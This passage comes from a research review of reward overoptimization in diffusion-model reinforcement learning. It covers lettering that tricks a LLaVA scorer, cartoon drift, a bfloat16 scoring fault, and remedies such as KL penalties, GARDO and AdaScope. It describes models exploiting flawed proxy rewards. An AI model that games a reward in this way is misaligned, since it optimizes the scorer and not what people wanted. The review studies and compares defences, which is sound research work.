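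Vision-language models can also give undeserved rewards when there is no writing in the image. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model checked whether a robot had completed an assembly task, and it often signalled success too early. The reward rose during training, but the environment's separate record of true success showed that the robot never completed the task. An equivalent check for the turtles would be to count the animals in a large sample of images throughout training, but Black and colleagues report no such count.

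The turtle picture fits Black and colleagues' definition of overoptimization less neatly than the noise does. It still shows recognizable turtles, so its distance from the base model is not the obvious problem. In their blog post, they describe overoptimization more loosely, as getting "a high reward in a non-useful way," which fits the lettering better.

Unwanted lettering has also appeared in recent models trained with other rewards. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, a much larger image generator, and examined 205 of its failures. Garbled or unrequested text was one of two recurring problems. In one example, the model put meaningless strings on a napkin although the prompt asked for no text. Their reward combined a predictor of human preferences with checklists about the prompt,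 so the cause may differ from that of the turtle captions, but they observed that some reward models can encourage garbled text.

### An unrequested cartoon style

Nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like during alignment training. The reward did not directly score style, and Black and colleagues had not intended the change.

"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" offers two explanations for the shift toward cartoon-like images, but tests neither. The shift may come from the base model's training data. Photographs of bears washing dishes are extremely rare, but a children's book might well contain such a scene, so the base model may draw it more easily as a cartoon. LLaVA may also recognize the content of simple, cartoon-like images more easily.

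The finished pictures cannot show whether LLaVA favors cartoons, because training could reinforce mostly cartoons even if LLaVA recognized every correct picture. As an invented example, suppose the base model draws 20 cartoons and 80 photographs of a bear washing dishes, and gets the scene right in 10 of the cartoons but only 4 of the photographs. Training would then reinforce 14 images, of which 10, or 71 percent, are cartoons.

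Suppose instead that the base model draws 50 cartoons and 50 photographs and gets 10 of each right, but LLaVA recognizes 9 of the correct cartoons and only 4 of the correct photographs. Cartoons then make up 9 of the 13 reinforced images, or 69 percent. The two explanations predict almost the same drift, and both could be true.

Other experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Having LLaVA describe many scenes, each as both a cartoon and a photograph, would show whether it describes cartoons more accurately. Training on commonly photographed activities, such as a dog catching a ball, would show whether the drift toward cartoons depends on unusual scenes.

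The cartoons may not count as a failure. The prompt "a bear washing dishes" does not mention style, so a cartoon satisfies it. The pictures had become more useful in the respect that Black and colleagues cared about, so their definition of overoptimization does not apply. The change is a drawback for users who want photographs, but how serious it is depends on whether the trained model still produces one when the prompt asks for it, which Black and colleagues do not report testing.

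Ban and colleagues found a clearer failure of this kind, with drift in the opposite direction. When a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the base model followed it, but the trained model moved toward photorealism. This shift was the other recurring problem among their 205 failures. Because it can be hard to tell from a single image whether it is too photorealistic, they compare it with the base model's image for the same prompt. DDPO's alignment reward scores each image without such a reference, so it could not directly measure a change in style.

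### A miscalculated aesthetic score

In the 2023 experiments, the model trained for aesthetic quality produced minimalist black-and-white line drawings. In the blog post, Black and colleagues interpreted these as showing what the LAION aesthetics predictor rates highly. But they acknowledged in a footnote that the scoring model was not exactly correct. This undermines their interpretation, because the drawings showed what a faulty copy of the predictor rated highly.

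People found the fault when they ran the experiment on different hardware. In July 2023, the GitHub user seashell123 (2023) asked in *reproducing the aesthetic experiment* why a new version of the code, written with the PyTorch library, did not produce the line drawings. The scores also didn't match, as the user's run started at about 5.5, above the 5.1 at which the paper's curve ended.

Kevin Black replied that he had run into the same problem while preparing the PyTorch version and had already traced it. When he gave identical images to the old and new scoring programs, they returned completely different scores. The layers that turn a CLIP embedding into a score were working properly, but the embeddings differed. He reports a figure for one image, whose two embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction.

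That is a large discrepancy for the same picture. If both embeddings have length 1, the distance between them is

$$\lVert e'-e\rVert=\sqrt{2-2(0.8)}\approx 0.63$$

An error in the embedding changes the score by an amount that depends on how the error aligns with the predictor's weights.

The difference in embeddings came from the TPU chips used in the original experiments. By default, TPUs multiply numbers in a format called bfloat16, even when a program supplies them in the more precise 32-bit format. Black first suspected JAX, the software library used in the original code, but it gave the same embeddings as PyTorch when he ran it on a CPU or GPU.

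A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant decimal digits, while bfloat16 keeps between two and three. Near 1, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.008 apart, so 1.003 rounds to 1. Each rounding error is small, but errors can accumulate because an image encoder performs many multiplications and its later layers use the results of earlier ones. Google's description of bfloat16 suggests that its effects are usually hard to notice. Black does not explain why CLIP's encoder was so sensitive to the format.

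There is good evidence that bfloat16 caused the wrong scores. Removing it made the two programs agree, and switching PyTorch to bfloat16 produced scores similar to those from the TPUs. Exactly how the wrong scores led to the line drawings is less certain. Black tried to recreate the drawings with PyTorch in bfloat16 and failed, probably because this setup did not round numbers exactly as a TPU does. He concluded that the drawings could be reproduced only on TPUs.

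Black finally compared both scorers on images from the LAION dataset. The faulty version gave similar scores to the ugliest meme and the most beautiful painting. This check requires no training and would have exposed the problem before the first run.

The fault had not been apparent during training because the score still rose and the pictures looked good. Black preferred the line drawings to the images from training with the corrected scorer, calling the drawings "way more eye-catching."

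This case does not fit the definition of overoptimization, because the model never trained on the LAION predictor's correct output. Early stopping would have produced a less thoroughly trained model with the same wrong goal.

The fault also partly undermines the original comparison between DDPO and reward-weighted regression. Both methods ran on TPUs, so the 2023 aesthetic curves can still show which one raised an arbitrary score faster, but not which one made better-looking pictures.

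The PyTorch version had a separate fault in its gradient synchronization. In September 2023 Black reported that the aesthetic experiment seemed to perform better after he fixed it. That error had weakened the optimization and could be found by comparing reward curves, whereas an error in the reward itself can leave the curve looking normal.

### Two versions of the paper

Black promised on GitHub to rerun the aesthetic experiments and update the paper. The January 2024 version differs from the May 2023 version in several ways relevant to these cases.

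| | May 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization | A section of the main results | An appendix |
| Counting example | Text loosely resembling the number | Also quotes "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles |
| Explanation for the cartoons | Training data | Training data or LLaVA |
| Aesthetic images | Line drawings | Stylized artwork |
| Fault in the aesthetic scorer | Not yet public | Not mentioned |

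The new description of the images suggests that Black and colleagues replaced the faulty results. The scores also suggest this, because the later version gives the base model an average of 5.95 for the prompt "wolf", well above the 5.1 that the original curve reached after training. But Black and colleagues do not mention a correction or bfloat16 in the later version. The explanation for the changes is on GitHub, and the blog post's footnote links to it.

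Overoptimization also became less prominent in the paper. The May 2023 version covered it last of four topics in the results and described the evidence as preliminary in the discussion. The January 2024 version moved the examples to an appendix and stated in the main text that the paper did not study the problem.

The blog post goes further than either version of the paper, saying that the model eventually destroyed all meaningful image content in every task. Black and colleagues repeat this claim for all the objectives on their project page, but illustrate it only for the two file-size rewards. The paper's two examples are the noise and the turtle lettering, and the turtle picture still has plenty of content. The claim may well be true of the aesthetic and alignment rewards too, since Black and colleagues saw those runs, but they published no example of it.

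The turtle picture shows that DDPO can produce a typographic attack that nobody designed. It does not show what share of the images contained lettering, whether a second run would have produced the same attack, or how many images LLaVA had scored before the lettering appeared. The paper reports only that the noise came "eventually". The 205 failures that Ban and colleagues examined show which problems recur in one trained model, but not how often they occur across all its images, because the audit covered only failures.

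## Later measurements of overoptimization and tests of remedies

People found the noise, the lettering and the cartoons by looking at the images. Later papers mostly rely on cross-reward evaluation, which means scoring a model's images with a reward function that was not used to train it. If the training reward keeps rising while the other score falls, the model has probably begun to exploit the training reward.

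The second reward is also a proxy, so this check can mislead. The LAION aesthetics predictor, for example, doesn't use the prompt, so its score may fall when a model learns to draw the four wolves the user asked for instead of one attractive wolf. The second score can also stay high while the pictures get worse, if both rewards fail to penalize the same defects. This is a realistic concern because the LAION predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore all rely on versions of CLIP.

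### DDPO against DPOK

At about the same time as DDPO, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) described DPOK, a policy gradient method that also penalizes KL divergence from the base model. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with rewards from ImageReward, a model that predicts how people rate images, on four prompts: a green rabbit, a cat and a dog, a dog on the moon, and "four wolves in the park".

Black and colleagues trained DDPO on the same reward and essentially the same prompts as DPOK, without a KL penalty, and scored the images with both ImageReward and the LAION predictor. After 20,000 scored images, DDPO was ahead of DPOK in every comparison, but within 25,000, its LAION score for "four wolves in the park" had dropped. They describe this as significant overoptimization, though not severe or unreasonably fast.

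The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Black and colleagues took DPOK's scores from its paper and used a learning rate 30 times as high as DPOK's. They also trained one model on all four prompts, whereas Fan and colleagues trained a separate model for each. DPOK's published scores stop at 20,000 images, so we can't tell from them whether a penalty would have prevented the later drop.

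The wolves may have been the weak point because ImageReward is relatively poor at counting. Fan and colleagues found that it matched people's choice of the better of two images 86 percent of the time on prompts about color, about 80 percent on location and on combinations of objects, and 74 percent on counts. Overoptimization would plausibly begin where the reward is least reliable, but a single prompt cannot establish the connection.

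Fan and colleagues argue that a model trained only on a learned reward may overfit to it and lose skills from its original training. They tested this on the green rabbit prompt. The model trained with the penalty achieved high ImageReward and aesthetic scores, while some pictures from the model trained without it had oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes. Eight people also compared DPOK's images with those from a supervised method, but not with those from DPOK without the penalty.

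### What the KL penalty does

KL regularization changes the training objective to

$$\max_\theta\ \ \mathbb E_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the base model. For finished images, the divergence involves the same intractable integral that DDPO was designed to avoid. Fan and colleagues therefore penalize an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps.

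The best model under the exact objective is the one that PRDP starts from, written here for finished images instead of denoising paths:

$$p^*(x)=\frac1Z\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

Substituting it into the objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term is constant and the divergence is never negative, so no model can do better than $p^*$. For two images, $Z$ cancels, which leaves the ratio that He and colleagues use:

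$$\frac{p^*(x^1)}{p^*(x^2)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x^1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^2)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x^1)-r(x^2)}{\beta}\right)$$

As an invented example, suppose that an image that exploits the reward is 100 times less likely than an ordinary image in the base model but scores 1 point higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the reward multiplies the exploit's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, making it about 220 times as likely as the ordinary image. With $\beta=0.5$, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the exploit is about 0.07 times as likely. The two are equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.22. A weak penalty can therefore leave the exploit dominant, and the right strength depends on how rare the exploit is and how much higher it scores, which developers rarely know in advance.

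The formula applies in the same way to a rare image that deserves its extra point. A base model that almost never draws a dolphin on a bike has to change a lot to do so regularly. Fan and colleagues give an example in which moving away from the base model helped. For the prompt "Four roses", the base model tended to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. Training on ImageReward made it draw flowers, and its score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

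Black and colleagues had another reason for leaving out the penalty. They cite Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) as suggesting that existing remedies, including KL regularization, may in practice be equivalent to stopping training early. If so, a developer could skip the penalty and keep the last good checkpoint, which Black and colleagues chose by hand. Testing this requires comparing penalized and unpenalized models at the same training reward, because a comparison after the same number of updates may show only that the penalized model has not trained as far.

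### Update frequency and neuron resets

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, made the comparison at equal training reward. They plotted training reward on the horizontal axis and a second reward on the vertical axis, so a curve that falls or flattens indicates overoptimization.

They ran DDPO with 2 updates per 256 images and again with 100. The more frequent updates raised the training reward faster but gave a worse second score at the same training reward. The 100-update version also used a third of the other's learning rate, so update frequency was not the only change. Even so, the result means that two models with the same training reward can be damaged to different degrees, depending on how they were trained.

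TDPO adds a small network, called a critic, that predicts the final reward from each partly denoised image. It subtracts this prediction from the actual reward, so different denoising steps can receive different multipliers. TDPO also updates the model after every step instead of adding up the gradients from all 50.

Zhang and colleagues then found that some neurons in TDPO's critic were dormant, meaning they had no activation on the training data. Earlier reinforcement learning work had treated dormant neurons as a defect and reset them to random values. In TDPO, resetting them made overoptimization worse, while resetting the active neurons reduced it. They suggest that active neurons overfit to early training and that dormant ones restrain the critic. Their improved version, TDPO-R, resets the active neurons every 10 rounds.

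Resetting active neurons worked better than adding a KL penalty when models were trained on the aesthetic score and evaluated with ImageReward. The size of that advantage depends on the strength of the penalty, which the paper's table of settings omits. The sample pictures, matched at an aesthetic score of about 7, also suggest that DDPO's output was less varied. Its animals had similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish".

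### Defects that several rewards miss

A second scorer helps little if it misses the same flaws as the first. Yunqi Hong and colleagues investigated this problem in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, published in January 2026. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image token by token, much as a language model writes text, rather than by diffusion. Their results therefore concern the reward functions, many of which diffusion researchers also use, and not DDPO itself.

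Separate models were trained on three rewards: HPS, a predictor of human preference; Grounding DINO, an object detector; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the targeted score but lowered the preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for composition and agreement with the prompt. The HPS run's scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of about 3,000 planned.

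For those 1,200 steps, the HPS model's HPS and aesthetic scores both rose while its images became oversaturated and unrealistic, so checking it with the aesthetic predictor would not have revealed the problem. Detectors and ORM had a different bias, toward simple scenes with the object in the center.

Combining HPS with the detector made the improvements steadier but smaller, and the images still looked saturated. Hong and colleagues found artifacts under every reward, including duplicated limbs, impossible tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

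To test whether the scorers could detect such defects, they assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artifacts. They counted how often a scorer scored the clean image higher, with a tie counting as half.

| Scorer | Accuracy on the 202 pairs |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 42% |
| HPS | 53% |
| ORM | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 58% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

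The aesthetic predictor did somewhat worse than the 50 percent expected by chance. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, which is unsurprising because a detector can recognize a chair even if one of its legs is bent.

Hong and colleagues added their own scorer, ArtifactReward. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. A program refined the wording of the question using about 200 labeled images. If those images overlap with the test pairs, the 80 percent figure overstates how well the scorer would do on new images.

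Adding ArtifactReward to HPS training raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates the images. The aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55, perhaps because the colors became less exaggerated. GPT-4o is also a proxy, however, and its ratings only partly fit the account that HPS training alone makes images worse. Without ArtifactReward, HPS training raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45 in the smaller of two Janus-Pro models and lowered it from 0.55 to 0.47 in the larger one.

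### Penalizing only the doubtful scores

In December 2025, He and colleagues introduced GARDO to address the problem by keeping the KL penalty but applying it selectively. In their main example, they used Flow-GRPO's group-based policy gradient to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, rewarding it for writing requested words legibly. Without a penalty, the model wrote the words but produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. The reward came from a program that reads text, which, like the file-size reward, measures only one attribute of an image.

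They adopt a formal definition of a hackable reward. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy, and $J(p,R)$ the average reward $R$ of a model $p$. The proxy is hackable relative to the base model if

$$J(p,R)<J(p_{\text{ref}},R)\quad\text{for some } p\in\arg\max_{p'}J(p',\tilde R)$$

Under this definition, a proxy reward is hackable if at least one model that maximizes it does worse than the base model on the true reward. Unlike Black and colleagues' definition, this one does not mention distance from the base model. It also describes the reward rather than a particular training run, so a reward can be hackable even if training never finds such a model. Applying the definition exactly requires access to the true reward, so He and colleagues use several other scorers instead.

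GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images whose training reward seems suspiciously high, which are the roughly 10 percent with the highest uncertainty. An image's uncertainty is the share of other images in the batch that it scores higher than on the training reward, minus the average share that it scores higher than on two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For example, if the training reward is for legible text and an image scores higher than 95 percent of its batch on that reward, but only 20 percent on aesthetics and 30 percent on ImageReward, its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

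GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the trained model, so the penalty limits how quickly the model changes but not how far it eventually moves from the original. To keep the results varied, GARDO gives extra weight to good images that differ from others in their group.

The table shows the results for text rendering. GARDO used neither PickScore nor HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, in training.

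| Model | Training steps | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| KL penalty on every image | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

At 600 steps, GARDO nearly matched the text accuracy of the unpenalized model without the same loss of quality. Because the two models' training rewards are so close, slower training probably doesn't explain the difference in quality. The ordinary penalty also protected quality, but its text accuracy was lower, at 0.86. It may only have slowed training, as the early-stopping argument suggests, and the table has no unpenalized checkpoint with the same accuracy to compare it with.

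By 1,400 steps, GARDO's PickScore and HPSv3 scores had fallen below the base model's. The same happened when He and colleagues trained on GenEval. GARDO and the unpenalized model both reached a GenEval score of 0.95, but GARDO scored 9.27 on HPSv3, while the unpenalized model scored 6.73. The base model had scored 9.70, so GARDO reduced the drop in HPSv3 but didn't eliminate it. Training with an ordinary penalty gave an HPSv3 score of 10.17 but a GenEval score of only 0.81.

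He and colleagues also report gains in aesthetic score and ImageReward, which they list as unseen metrics. These gains are weaker evidence because GARDO uses the same two scorers to decide which images to penalize. The aesthetic predictor also did worse than chance on Hong and colleagues' pairs. GARDO may still have worked because blur and noise are easier to detect than an extra limb, but a gate built from these scorers could miss subtler defects.

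A strong penalty can limit what a model learns, as a counting experiment by He and colleagues shows. They trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1 percent of the time. Models with a KL penalty on every image reached 9 percent at $\beta=0.04$ and 27 percent at $\beta=0.01$, compared with 28 percent without a penalty and 38 percent with GARDO. The weaker penalty barely reduced success on this test, though it did lower accuracy on the counts used in training.

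### The same reward for every denoising step

Two papers from 2026 attribute much of the overoptimization to how policy gradient methods distribute the reward. DDPO multiplies the gradient of every denoising step by the same final score. Yan, Cheng and colleagues argue in *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) that this is harmful both early and late in denoising. Early on, the image is mostly noise, and a step has little to do with the final score. Near the end, the content is settled, so training those steps mainly adjusts details to raise the score.

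Their method, AdaScope, trains only the steps in between. It estimates the finished image at each step, starts training when the image's agreement with the prompt stops changing erratically, and ends when the gain in reward levels off. On average, it trained from about step 5 to step 32. They compared methods at the point where each reached an aesthetic score of 7:

| Method | Hours to reach 7 | ImageReward | PickScore | Diversity (LPIPS) |
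|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 12.3 | 0.97 | 21.4 | 0.581 |
| DDPO with AdaScope | 5.16 | 1.03 | 21.7 | 0.672 |
| TDPO | 9.45 | −0.47 | 21.3 | 0.412 |
| TDPO with AdaScope | 4.37 | 0.07 | 21.6 | 0.604 |

AdaScope more than halved DDPO's training time and increased diversity, but it improved the second rewards only slightly. When AdaScope was added to another method, D3PO, the ImageReward score fell from 0.89 to 0.76.

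The TDPO results are hard to reconcile with those from 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that TDPO kept a better ImageReward score than DDPO at the same aesthetic score, whereas Yan and colleagues found a far worse one. Both groups used simple animal prompts, but Zhang and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and Yan and colleagues from v1.5. A difference in implementation could also be responsible. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, TDPO's advantage in the earlier paper is weak evidence for that paper's explanation of overoptimization.

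*Do Less, Achieve More* attributes overoptimization essentially to rewards that fail to capture human preferences, and says that copying the final reward to every step makes it worse. A few months later, *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by the same lead researchers, describes the problem as "fundamentally rooted" in giving every step the same reward. Its method, SGPO, divides denoising into three stages. It rewards the early steps for moving away from the initial noise, trains the middle steps on the preference reward while encouraging variety, and discourages unnecessary changes in the late steps. The paper reports average gains of 26.7 percent in quality and 36.7 percent in convergence speed.

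The stronger claim conflicts with the mathematics of the policy gradient. Giving every step the final reward makes the gradient estimate noisier, but its average is still correct, and the best images under the reward stay the same. If the scorer gives oversaturated images higher scores, perfect credit for each step would still lead toward oversaturation. Skipping the late steps may instead help by preventing training from changing the fine details that some scorers score too highly. It would then constrain the model, much as a KL penalty does.

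### Reward, optimizer or distance

Each diagnosis of overoptimization suggests a different remedy. Hong and colleagues attribute it to the scorers, so they add a scorer that detects artifacts. Yan and colleagues change the optimizer. Black and colleagues define overoptimization partly as moving too far from the base model, which a KL penalty limits.

Distance from the starting model looks like the least convincing cause of overoptimization. The model that learned to draw roses instead of whiskey improved by moving away from its starting point, and GARDO preserved most of the image quality while repeatedly moving its reference point. Distance may still be a useful warning sign, since learned scorers tend to be less reliable on images unlike those they trained on.

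The other two explanations can both be true. An imperfect reward gives high scores to many images, some good and some bad, and the optimizer affects which of them the model learns to produce first. That would explain why methods with the same training reward can produce images of different quality. With enough training, though, even a better optimizer could still lead the model to produce a bad image that scores higher than every good one.

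A more direct test would train the same diffusion model with an ordinary reward and with a repaired one, each with and without selecting denoising steps. People would then compare images from versions that had moved equally far from the base model. The experiments so far vary only some of these factors, and most use another automated scorer instead of human judges.
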